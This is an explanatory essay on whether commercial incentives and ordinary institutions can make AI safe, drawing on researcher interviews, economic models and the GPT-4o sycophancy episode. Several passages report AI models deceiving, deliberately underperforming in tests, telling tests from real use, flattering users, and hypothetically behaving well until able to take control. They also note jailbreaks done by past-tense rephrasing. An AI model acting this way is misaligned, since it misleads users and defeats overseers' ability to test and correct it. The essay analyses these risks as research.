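# Can AI Safety Be Left to Markets and Ordinary Institutions?

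## What it means to leave AI safety to the market and to ordinary institutions

Safety by default is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will become safe enough through ordinary commercial, scientific and political incentives, without special effort or new institutions. People who hold this view often have in mind cars and aircraft, which were dangerous at first. Customers, engineers, insurers, courts and legislatures made them much safer over some decades, though nobody directed the whole process. People who reject the view think AI differs from a car in who gets hurt and in how fast the product changes. The dispute affects policy decisions, such as whether a government should test the most capable models before their release or wait for harm and then legislate.

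The strongest form of the claim is that nobody profits from a system that fails. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants correct diagnoses, and a bank that lets a model transfer money wants the transfers to go through. As AI enters work where mistakes are serious, buyers will turn down unreliable products, so developers will have to make their models dependable in order to sell them. The riskiest uses would then also have the most demanding customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes it as accepted wisdom in law and economics that market forces give companies a reason to make their products safe. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, adds that a developer could lose its users' trust through a risky release, so long-term business interest may favour safety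 more than short-term competition would suggest.

### Three things called safety

Whether the claim is right depends heavily on what "safe" means. It can mean reliability for the buyer, in the sense that the product does what the customer paid for without hurting the customer. The hospital and the bank care about this kind of safety, and the commercial argument is strongest for it.

Safety can also mean avoiding harm to third parties, people who didn't buy the system or choose to use it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the safety report, cite non-consensual intimate imagery as an example. The person depicted suffers the psychological and social harm but has no part in the sale of the system.

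Finally, there is catastrophic or irreversible harm, which is damage so large or lasting that nobody can correct it afterwards. Human extinction is the extreme case, and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems is another example.

Making models more reliable does not automatically reduce the other harms, and it can make them worse. A customer who wants a fake intimate picture is satisfied when the model produces a convincing one. A model that follows instructions more dependably is more useful to both honest businesses and fraudsters.

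### The AI Impacts interviews

The best-known arguments for safety by default concern catastrophe and come from people who work on catastrophic risk. In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of advanced AI, interviewed researchers about why they expected things to go well. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) lists five interviewees: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Because the interviewers sought out relative optimists, the interviews illustrate the optimistic case but provide little evidence of how many researchers share it.

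Shah summarised four of the conversations, including his own, in his *Alignment Newsletter* and found that the four men agreed on three points. They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps in capability unlikely. They expected the problem to become easier once people knew more about powerful systems. They also expected the existing machine-learning community to try to fix the problem as the evidence came in. Their optimism rests on what researchers will do when they see trouble, and hardly at all on customers refusing bad products.

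Christiano argues, as Shah summarises it, that developers will obviously try to build systems that do what people want. Any one of several "saving throws" would then be enough to prevent doom: there may be no problem at all, a little effort may be enough to cope with it, or people may coordinate not to build the dangerous systems. He estimated that AI risk lowered the expected value of the future by about 10 percent and that a concerted effort could bring this down to 5 percent, which is a reason to work on safety.

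Hanson, an economist, expected AI to progress in small steps, as most other technologies have, and thought very powerful systems were on the order of centuries away. He also read the economic literature on principals and agents, where one party acts on another's behalf, as showing that the losses stay bounded even when the agent is smarter than the principal. Shah could not find work to support that reading. Hanson thought it was right for perhaps a hundred people to be studying the problem then, with most of the effort saved until there was a concrete design to work on. His timescale looks hard to defend today. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that AI had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and that its capabilities were improving significantly from month to month. But Hanson's argument about small steps does not depend on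 his timescale.

Gleave gave about a 10 percent chance that AI safety is as hard as a caricature of the most pessimistic school's view, in which any design without a mathematical foundation is unsafe. He expected researchers to solve safety problems eventually and thought they held back because the work still seemed premature. But he thought the field was not then doing the good science and engineering that safe, reliable systems require. He would have worried more if he had seen stronger arms-race dynamics.

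The number that people remember comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview held on August 6, 2019, when Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley. When Bergal asked how likely things were to go well by default, he answered 80 to 90 percent, then 90, and remarked that this felt far too confident. In the interview's summary, this figure is the chance, before he took other researchers' opinions into account, that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even with no additional intervention from current longtermists (people who give great weight to the long-run future). A note in the transcript excludes every other kind of existential risk from AI, so the 90 percent does not cover people who use AI to do harm. It also does not cover a slow handover, which Shah called still possible, in which AI systems come to run the economy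 and humans lose their say.

The post *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* shortened this to a 90 percent chance that "AI systems will be safe without additional intervention", which is a far broader claim. Even the narrower claim leaves about a one in ten chance of extinction, which no aviation regulator would call safe.

The figure also depends on AI improving gradually. This was Shah's most important reason, because systems would then fail in small ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and people would learn from the small failures. If instead a system went from below human level to far beyond any human within a week, he put the chance of doom at around 70 percent or more, though he admitted that he had no clear picture of such a world. By gradual he meant without a leap, so that a system twice as capable as a human would be followed by one three times as capable and then four,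 though these steps could come quickly.

Shah's other main disagreement with pessimists was over how well developers would fix problems. The pessimists he had in mind expect developers to patch the visible fault, redeploy and hope it works. Shah pointed to fairness, where a great deal of research followed after people noticed that AI systems treated groups unequally. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which he defended on the grounds that the benefits outweighed the harm. A reader of the newsletter replied that machine learning has a strong culture of trying random fixes until something appears to work. Shah wrote that he did not know where the difference in intuitions came from.

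### What Shah thinks now

Shah now heads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. On June 2, 2026, 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on large-scale problems, published a long interview with Shah. Wiblin, the host, recorded it on December 4, 2025, so it reflects the AI systems of that time. Shah stressed that he spoke only for himself.

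His position has not changed much. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals disastrously different from people's, is plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it. He knows of no compelling argument that it happens by default. He grants that training might well teach a model to deceive. But developers train on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so he would expect a model to cheat for a good score at the end of the week rather than plan to take over the world. He still expects people to see many of the problems in advance.

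Shah, the most quoted optimist about safety by default, makes two concessions that matter a great deal for that view. He sees little evidence of safety in the fact that present models seem helpful and easy to steer, which reassures many people. His original worry was about systems whose reasoning humans can no longer follow, and those did not yet exist. He also doubts that companies can bind themselves, because they can later get out of commitments they publish. He cites the successive weakenings of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the company's safety promises, and thinks its strong wording was a mistake to begin with. He would like to see outside evaluators with real access to the companies. That would require a new institution, or something close to one, in addition to markets and ordinary institutions.

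Christiano has become more worried. 80,000 Hours introduced his 2026 Hinton Lectures by describing him as a careful thinker who "finally sounds the alarm". It reports that he expects AI capabilities to improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research.

### When people keep using something dangerous

The interviews leave open when incentives would restrain a dangerous technology. Garfinkel addressed this question in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum (as bgarfinkel) and in the exchange below it, starting with the example of planes. If the risk of dying in a crash outweighs the value of flying, people will not fly. If it does not, they will fly and be better off on average, despite occasional deaths. Either way, planes do not make the world worse. An unsafe technology does great damage only when its accidents mainly harm people who do not use it, as when a virus escapes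 from a laboratory.

Let *b* be the value of one unit of the technology to its user, *p* the expected harm from accidents to that user, and *e* the expected harm from accidents to everyone else. The user adopts the technology when *b* > *p*. Its adoption makes the world worse off when *e* > *b* − *p*. For a passenger plane, *e* is small, so the two conditions rarely hold at once.

Garfinkel expected such cases to be uncommon and short-lived, because the more dangerous a technology is, the less anyone wants to use it, and because he saw accidents as largely an engineering problem that everyone has some incentive to solve. He worried more about technologies that do harm even when they work perfectly.

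Another forum member objected that competition can overturn this, citing the nuclear bombers in Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. American policymakers openly weighed the risk of an accident against military advantage when deciding how many nuclear-armed bombers to keep in the air, if any. Several crashed, including one over Greenland in 1968, though none of the crashes set off a nuclear explosion. Denmark had good reason to want the risk removed, but it could not build a safer substitute for the American deterrent, and the United States ignored the nuclear-free zone Denmark had declared. Missiles and submarines eventually replaced the patrols. In the notation above, a large part of *b* was an advantage over the Soviet Union, which the user counts in full even though the rival's loss cancels it for the world as a whole.

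Garfinkel answered that people will keep using something dangerously unsafe only if three conditions hold. Each unit must give its user a large benefit at a small personal risk, it must put others at large risk, and its safety must improve only slowly. He wrote that nuclear weapons meet all three conditions, partly because the danger lies in people's decisions, which engineers cannot simply design away. He found it easiest to imagine AI meeting them if AI systems resemble superweapons, and much harder if the technology arrives as many ordinary applications spread over time. The objector broadly agreed with him.

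It is still unclear whether frontier AI fits the pattern. The benefit to the developer is large. The personal risk to a developer's staff depends on the harm. They would die in an extinction like everyone else, which is one reason Shah thinks racing is irrational. On slow improvement, Bengio and colleagues find that general-purpose systems are on the whole becoming more reliable and secure. They also find that computer scientists still cannot give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, which engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to give.

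### The case from market failure

The economic counterargument, from the same 2026 report, is that private companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many harms from AI fall on third parties. A company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Courts may not correct this, because it is unclear how existing liability law applies when the developer, the application builder, the firm deploying the system and the user all contributed to the harm.

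An *externality* is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price does not reflect it. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* compares harms from AI with pollution and tobacco. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, says that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the economy, but that nobody would be left to hold them liable if the same AI led to human extinction.

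*Hidden quality* means that buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, so sellers cannot charge more for taking care and lose no sales by being careless. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* adds that companies will also spend too little on safety if they are themselves misinformed about how safe their product is. This could happen with AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a customer comparing those scores would not have noticed the change.

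The *pacing problem* is the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by using more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

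Product liability and safety regulation exist largely to correct for externalities and for product quality that buyers cannot judge. A defender of safety by default can fairly count them among the ordinary institutions. But law tends to lag behind technology (the pacing problem), which delays these corrections and so complicates the defence.

None of this shows that developers spend too little on safety, or by how much. At this level of generality, the optimist's example of aircraft and the critic's example of a polluted river are both analogies. Bengio and colleagues write that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch. The 2025 edition was more explicit that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that the concern rested on economic theory and findings from other fields.

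### Five links

It helps to break the optimistic argument into steps, so that evidence can bear on each. For ordinary incentives to correct a danger from AI, all of the following must happen:

1. The harm hurts someone who can press the developer.
2. Someone sees the harm and traces it to its source.
3. The developer gains by fixing it.
4. The fix removes the cause and not only the symptom.
5. The fix arrives before irreversible harm.

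The argument works only if all five links in the chain hold. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In practice the links are not independent, because when a harm affects paying customers, somebody will notice it and the developer will want to fix it. The chain looks strong for such harms. The developer also gets more than one chance to fix an unreliable product, because customers will complain again if the first repair fails.

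Developers face the least pressure when the people harmed have nothing to withhold from them. A buyer can cancel a contract, but a woman whose face appears in a fabricated picture can at best sue or lobby, and both are slow.

Detecting a harm and tracing its cause is partly a technical problem. Shah argued in 2019 that any route to extinction would almost certainly involve an AI system deceiving people, and said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a milder deception first. When AI Impacts' interviewers asked whether people might mistake the deception for an ordinary malfunction, he had no particular argument to rule that out. Researchers have since seen early signs of deception in experiments, where, according to Bengio and colleagues, models have been shown to be able to give false information to complete a task and deliberately underperform in tests. But models have also become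 better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes it easier for a dangerous capability to go unnoticed before release.

A developer can want safety and still be slow to improve it, for reasons that have nothing to do with greed. Shah told Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours, that outsiders would do best to think of AI companies as apathetic, though the people in them do care. He explained that Google's Gemini model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, language coverage and following instructions, and a change meant to improve safety can make the model worse at any of the others. A company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time.

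The same constraint affects whether a fix addresses the cause of a problem. The model is the hardest thing to change, so when a problem turns up in use, the quick fix is usually a filter around the model that catches particular requests. Shah acknowledges that filters cannot solve everything. Changes to the model can also be shallow. Researchers have bypassed the safety training of some models by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

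AI progress can be gradual and still be fast. Engineers can learn from a series of small failures in quick succession, provided that none of them is fatal, but legislatures and courts need months or years. Shah expects that if AI drastically speeds up AI research, it will speed up technical safety work about as much. He is much less sure that it will do the same for governance, partly because the people who govern may not want to use the tools. Practice on weaker systems also can't fully prepare developers for the point at which systems become strong enough to take control. A system that knew where that point lay could behave well until it got there, and the methods tested on weaker systems would then have to work on the stronger one at the first attempt.

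## How customer demand pays for safety, and which risks it reaches

A travel agency runs a chatbot on its website using a language model rented from an AI developer. A customer asks whether she can cancel her booking, and the chatbot confidently gives her wrong legal advice. She loses her deposit, demands it back from the agency and tells other people about it. The agency can train the model further on its own past conversations, or it can offer the developer more money for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. In the second case, the customer's complaint helps fund the developer's training.

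The agency in this story is a *deployer*, a firm or public body that uses a developer's model in its own product or work. The developer may never hear of the customer, and its name may never come up. It will spend money on her problem only if the deployer's loss somehow gives it a financial reason to.

### From the complaint to the training budget

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses competing travel agencies as the example for a mathematical model of this chain. One provider rents out a language model to several deployers who compete for the same customers. Only the deployers lose money when the chatbot misbehaves, through damaged reputation or fines. Everyone cares only about profit, and they act in this order:

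1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider knows at the first step that a safer model will save the deployers money, and that at the second step it can charge them a higher fee and keep part of that saving. This gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even though accidents never cost it anything directly.

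Safety enters the model through the deployer's cost of serving a customer:

*c* = *a* + *b* / *n*^β

Here *c* is the average cost of one booking, including accidents, and *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The term *b* is the extra accident cost per booking before any additional safety training, *n* is the amount of safety training data, and *β* describes how quickly accidents decline as the data grow. The formula follows the scaling laws of machine learning, in which a model's errors fall as a power of the amount of data.

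In a hypothetical example where *a* is $50, *b* is $1 and β is 0.5, a booking costs $51 at the starting point of *n* = 1, $50.10 with 100 training examples, and $50.01 with 10,000. The first hundred examples save 90 cents per booking, and the next 9,900 save only 9 cents.

The agency will therefore stop adding training examples at some point. Suppose every extra dollar of cost per booking reduces its profit by $10,000, and a training example costs $5. The hundredth example then saves the agency $5.04 and the next saves $4.96, so it stops at 100. Tsoy's general formula for the stopping point is (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where *A* is the profit lost per dollar of extra cost and λ (lambda) is the price of an example.

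The provider's training counts towards the same total, but its data count for less than the agency's because they are less specific to travel. If the provider's training is equivalent to 25 of the agency's own examples, the agency adds 75, and if it is equivalent to 150, the agency adds none. The provider's work replaces some or all of the agency's, but the total never falls below 100.

### Who invests too much, and who too little

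Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more bookings. Some of these come from rivals, whose losses the agency ignores when deciding how much to invest. With ten agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that each agency collects about 2.5 times as much safety data as would be best for their joint profit. But as more agencies enter, each earns less and has less reason to invest.

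The provider is in the opposite position. Its training benefits every deployer at once, but it receives only the share of the benefit that it can bargain for. Suppose 100 agencies subscribe, and the provider obtains half of what its training saves them. Suppose its examples also cost $5 each, and that they replace a number of each agency's own examples equal to the square root of how many the provider collects. The provider then collects 625 examples, which replace 25 of each agency's own, and each agency adds 75. Joint profit would be $3,125 higher if the provider collected 2,500 examples, which would replace 50, and each agency added only 50. The agencies would be willing to pay for the extra training together, but each negotiates alone.

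In this example, every customer gets an equally safe chatbot either way, but the industry pays more than it needs to. The provider's shortfall becomes a safety problem when a model has so many users that deployers leave all the training to the provider, because then nobody makes up the difference.

"Too much" investment here means more than is best for profit. Tsoy also finds that, when competition is intense, deployers can invest more than would be best for firms and consumers together. But that comparison leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so it is not evidence that chatbots are too safe. When Tsoy includes this harm in an appendix, the effect is ambiguous, because a safer service costs less to run and sells more, and more sales mean more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

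The same arithmetic shows the effect of an externality. Suppose the mistakes that cost the agency $1 per booking cost other people another $7. Because the agency pays only its own $1, it trains on 100 examples. If it had to pay the full cost, *b* would be $8 and, leaving aside any effect on its sales, it would train on 400, which would halve the avoidable accidents.

Tsoy limits the model to low-impact errors that more training data reduce in a predictable way, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and says that the analysis does not cover catastrophic risks, which is a large exclusion. An agency can learn the value of *b* from a steady flow of complaints, but there is no such flow before a catastrophe, and the agency could never lose more than it is worth. The model also assumes that the deployers are alike and that AI does not allow one of them to drive the others out of business.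 The model is purely theoretical, and Tsoy estimates none of its quantities from real contracts or budgets.

### A weak rule on the deployer

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a rule making the agency, but not the developer, responsible for the chatbot's safety can make the product less safe than no rule at all. Such a rule might seem reasonable to a legislature if the agency knows its customers best.

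In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The provider builds the AI model to some level of safety, and the deployer raises it further. Each pays the square of the amount it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Customers pay for safety, and the revenue from the finished product equals its safety level. The two firms agree beforehand how to share the revenue.

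If the provider and the deployer split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. Each firm earns a profit of 0.1875 (half of 0.50, minus 0.25 squared).

Now a law requires the deployer's finished product to reach at least 0.49. The product was already above that level, but the law lets the provider do nothing and leave all the work to the deployer. Reaching 0.49 alone costs the deployer 0.2401 of its 0.245 share of the revenue, and it stays in business because it still makes a small profit. The provider collects 0.245 for no effort. Without the law, doing nothing would have been less profitable for the provider than contributing, because the deployer would have added only its usual 0.25 and the provider's half of the revenue would have been 0.125.

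In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the firms also renegotiate how they split revenue once they know the rule. The provider gets about 88 percent of the revenue and nearly doubles its profit, while the deployer makes no profit. Safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

A loss of 0.01 is small, but the size of the loss depends on where the legislature sets the minimum. If the firms share revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that level, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one moderately above 0.50 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak rule on the deployer will reduce safety whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. The effect also appeared when they solved 49,686 versions of the game in which the firms invest in performance as well as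 safety.

In their model, regulating both firms solves the problem. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Without regulation, each firm wants the other to invest more, but neither can rely on a promise to do so because the other would gain by breaking it. Regulation makes the promise binding, which may help explain why AI companies sometimes ask for it.

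Tsoy's model does not reproduce the backfiring effect. A minimum below the level that deployers would reach anyway has no effect in the model, and a higher minimum increases safety investment without reducing the provider's share of it. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a stylised cost function and not directly modelling competition and bargaining between the firms.

The two sets of equations suggest a more specific reason. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated deployer adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives. The provider keeps investing in safety because doing less would make the product worse and reduce revenue. That incentive disappears once a law forces the deployer to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, deployers fill the gap even without a law because they lose money on accidents, so a weak law gives the provider no new opportunity to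 do less. The timing of the bargain also matters. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after the deployers have seen how much training it did, and it gets a lower fee if it leaves them more work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms fix their shares before anyone invests.

Which model is closer to reality therefore depends on whether the deployer can make up for the provider's neglect. A travel agency can probably teach a chatbot its own cancellation terms. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the harder example of a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. The company can check the summaries but cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model. Laufer adds that the theoretical model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The European Union's AI Act places different duties on providers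 and deployers.

### Legible and illegible problems

In both models the buyer knows how safe the product is. This is nearly true for the wrong advice about cancellation, because the customer complains and the agency can find the sentence in its records. But some faults would not be discovered this way. For example, holidaymakers would not notice if the same chatbot could also help somebody design a pathogen.

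Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, describes this difference as a spectrum, which he simplifies into two classes. A safety problem is *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so that they are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while the problem is visibly unsolved. They may well go ahead despite an *illegible* problem, which is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai's examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. Customers seem unlikely to write requirements about either into a purchasing contract.

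Dai concludes that if leaders delay release only for the problems they understand, solving those legible problems brings the release date forward and leaves less time for the others. Work on legible problems could then have low or even negative value for someone worried about extinction, and making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it. For safety by default, this would mean that customer demand can do harm even when it works as intended. It would pay for the fixes a product needs before it can be sold, and nothing would delay its release once they were done.

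The argument assumes that leaders will wait to deploy AI until its legible problems are solved. One commenter on Dai's post doubts this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after a very legible failure, in which the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another objection, which Dai attributes to Christiano, is that researchers may have to solve the legible problems first, because work on today's models builds the knowledge that the harder problems require.

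A defender of the market can also argue that many alignment problems will not stay hidden. A model that pursues its own goals would be unreliable in ordinary tasks, and customers would complain about it as they would about any other defect. This is plausible for a model that misbehaves often, but much less so for one that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. Until then, commercial pressure would reward it for appearing to do what its users want.

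Even visible safety may not attract buyers. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in its 1956 Lifeguard campaign and gained no competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that Robert McNamara, who championed the campaign, was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Unlike a seat belt, much of AI safety protects people other than the buyer and is hard for buyers to see.

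### Which safety scores rise with capability

Buyers who cannot inspect a model can look at its test scores, but a score labelled "safety" may mostly measure how capable the model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety.

They reduced the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to one capability score per model, using the weighted combination that accounts for the most variation among the models. Then they measured how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. If a benchmark follows it closely, developers will improve on it merely by building better models, and customers who pay for those models are already paying for the improvement.

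Scores on many benchmarks rose with capability, including tests of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, tests of whether it recognises what people consider morally wrong, and ratings of how well it answers users' requests. Other benchmarks showed little connection to capability, including tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, safety fell as capability rose, because more capable models knew more that was dangerous.

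The models in that study are now old, and a correlation across models does not establish causation. Developers also choose what to train for, so benchmark scores that did not rise with capability in 2024 could still rise later if someone funded the work. A problem that correlates closely with capability can still be important, but the correlation suggests that ordinary commercial progress will solve much of it, as the optimists claim. Weakly correlated problems need separate funding.

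A later study from some of the same researchers, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), measured accuracy and honesty separately, which a buyer could easily confuse. It established what a model believed, then pressured it to say something else. Larger models' beliefs were more often true, but the models were no more honest about them. A travel agency would see its chatbot's accuracy in daily business, but would discover the dishonesty only if the chatbot had some reason to lie to customers.

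### When users prefer the less safe model

The buyers discussed so far may not notice a risk or may not bear the harm it causes, but sometimes buyers prefer the risk.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and could validate their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so customer demand had influenced training directly. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

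The update also did well in the checks before release. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the figures were positive. It later said this was the wrong decision.

Optimists and pessimists can both cite this episode. The fault became public within days and the company reversed it within the week, far faster than any regulator would have. But it became public because the flattery was so extreme that people made fun of it. A model that flattered users a little less might have stayed in use, with good ratings.

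Many users also remained attached to GPT-4o after the rollback, and some protested when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 because they found the old model warmer. OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. The protests don't necessarily show demand for flattery, since warmth is different and people had other reasons to miss the model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Part of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, who was not a customer.

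In Tsoy's formula, a flattering answer hardly counts as an accident. The deployer gets no complaints and may get more business, so *b* is close to zero or even negative. More training data would then only help the developer give users what they like.

### When the customer wants fewer restrictions

A large customer can put its preferences into a contract. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By early 2026 the two were openly disputing how the department could use Claude, Anthropic's model. The department wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

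Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a statement of February 26. He argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The department said that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier should not restrict the military's lawful use of a product. That is a serious argument about who should have authority in a democracy, and people can accept it without thinking that the restrictions were bad for safety.

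Anthropic refused to give in, and on February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained comparable protections.

The two exceptions concern different kinds of safety. The weapons exception was partly about reliability, which an army has its own reasons to want. The surveillance exception protected people outside the contract, and the customer's money gave Anthropic a reason to drop it. Anthropic kept it at a cost that a less determined company, or one with weaker finances, might not have accepted.

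Other customers who had followed the dispute took Anthropic's side, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the following weekend. Anthropic also went to court, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against it. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while the case over it continued.

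## Whether spending on safety has grown with demand

If customers pay for safety, developers should invest more in it as they sell more. Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power a developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the chance or size of harm. This investment should grow at least as fast as revenue and the use of AI in places like hospitals and banks, where mistakes are serious. It should grow fastest for harms that buyers suffer. If it grew just as fast for harms to outsiders, regulation, philanthropy or the convictions of a company's staff would be more likely causes than customer demand.

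Revenue is only a rough guide to how much a developer should spend on safety. A method for detecting deception costs the same to invent whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, so a developer could reasonably let safety research shrink as a share of sales. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this fixed cost also leaves companies with too little reason to invest, because they must spend the money up front and much of the benefit goes to rivals. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject, since he works for a company that insures AI risks, but the reasoning is standard economics.

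### Why nobody has an audited figure

Accounting rules have no separate category for AI safety spending. Alphabet and Meta publish audited totals for research and development but don't disclose how much of that money went to making models safe.

An auditor would struggle to separate safety spending from product spending. A developer may use a single training run to teach a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes, to stop inventing facts and to format tables properly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Christiano saw it as safety research, but the method later helped turn raw language models into ChatGPT, a product people would pay for, so OpenAI's spending on it could count as either. A company reporting its own safety budget would have to choose a definition, and would have an obvious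 reason to choose a wide one.

A fall in safety spending can also be a good sign, because engineers sometimes find cheaper safeguards. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", filters that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, added about 24 percent to the computing cost of running a model. A more efficient version from early 2026 added about 1 percent, so the company spent less on filtering each query.

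Researchers therefore count what they can see from outside, mostly papers, people and published test results.

### Safety's share of research papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a machine-learning model to identify AI safety articles in a very large collection of academic work. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, also put the share at 2 percent for 2017 to 2022. These rounded figures suggest that safety research grew about as fast as the rest of the field.

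The 2 percent figure depends on how ETO defined AI safety. ETO explains that the field has no authoritative definition, so it had to write its own, which it deliberately made broad enough to include algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning.

A narrower count shows a steep rise. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It did not count work on fairness, privacy or ordinary reliability as safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 (nine papers) to 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.2 percent in 2024, 6.1 percent in 2025 and 8.3 percent in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences because the third was still to come.

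The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers the same three conferences and three others. It uses keyword searches to identify papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. These made up about 8 percent of papers at the large general conferences in 2025, and Stanford describes that share as flat since 2019.

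Most of the disagreement comes from the definitions, since fairness and privacy were already popular subjects in 2019. It is harder to explain why Stanford's own subcategory of security and safety grew by 23 percent between 2024 and 2025 while the narrow count doubled. Researchers may have begun to describe similar work in AI safety terms as those terms became fashionable, and a classifier applied only to abstracts would count this as growth.

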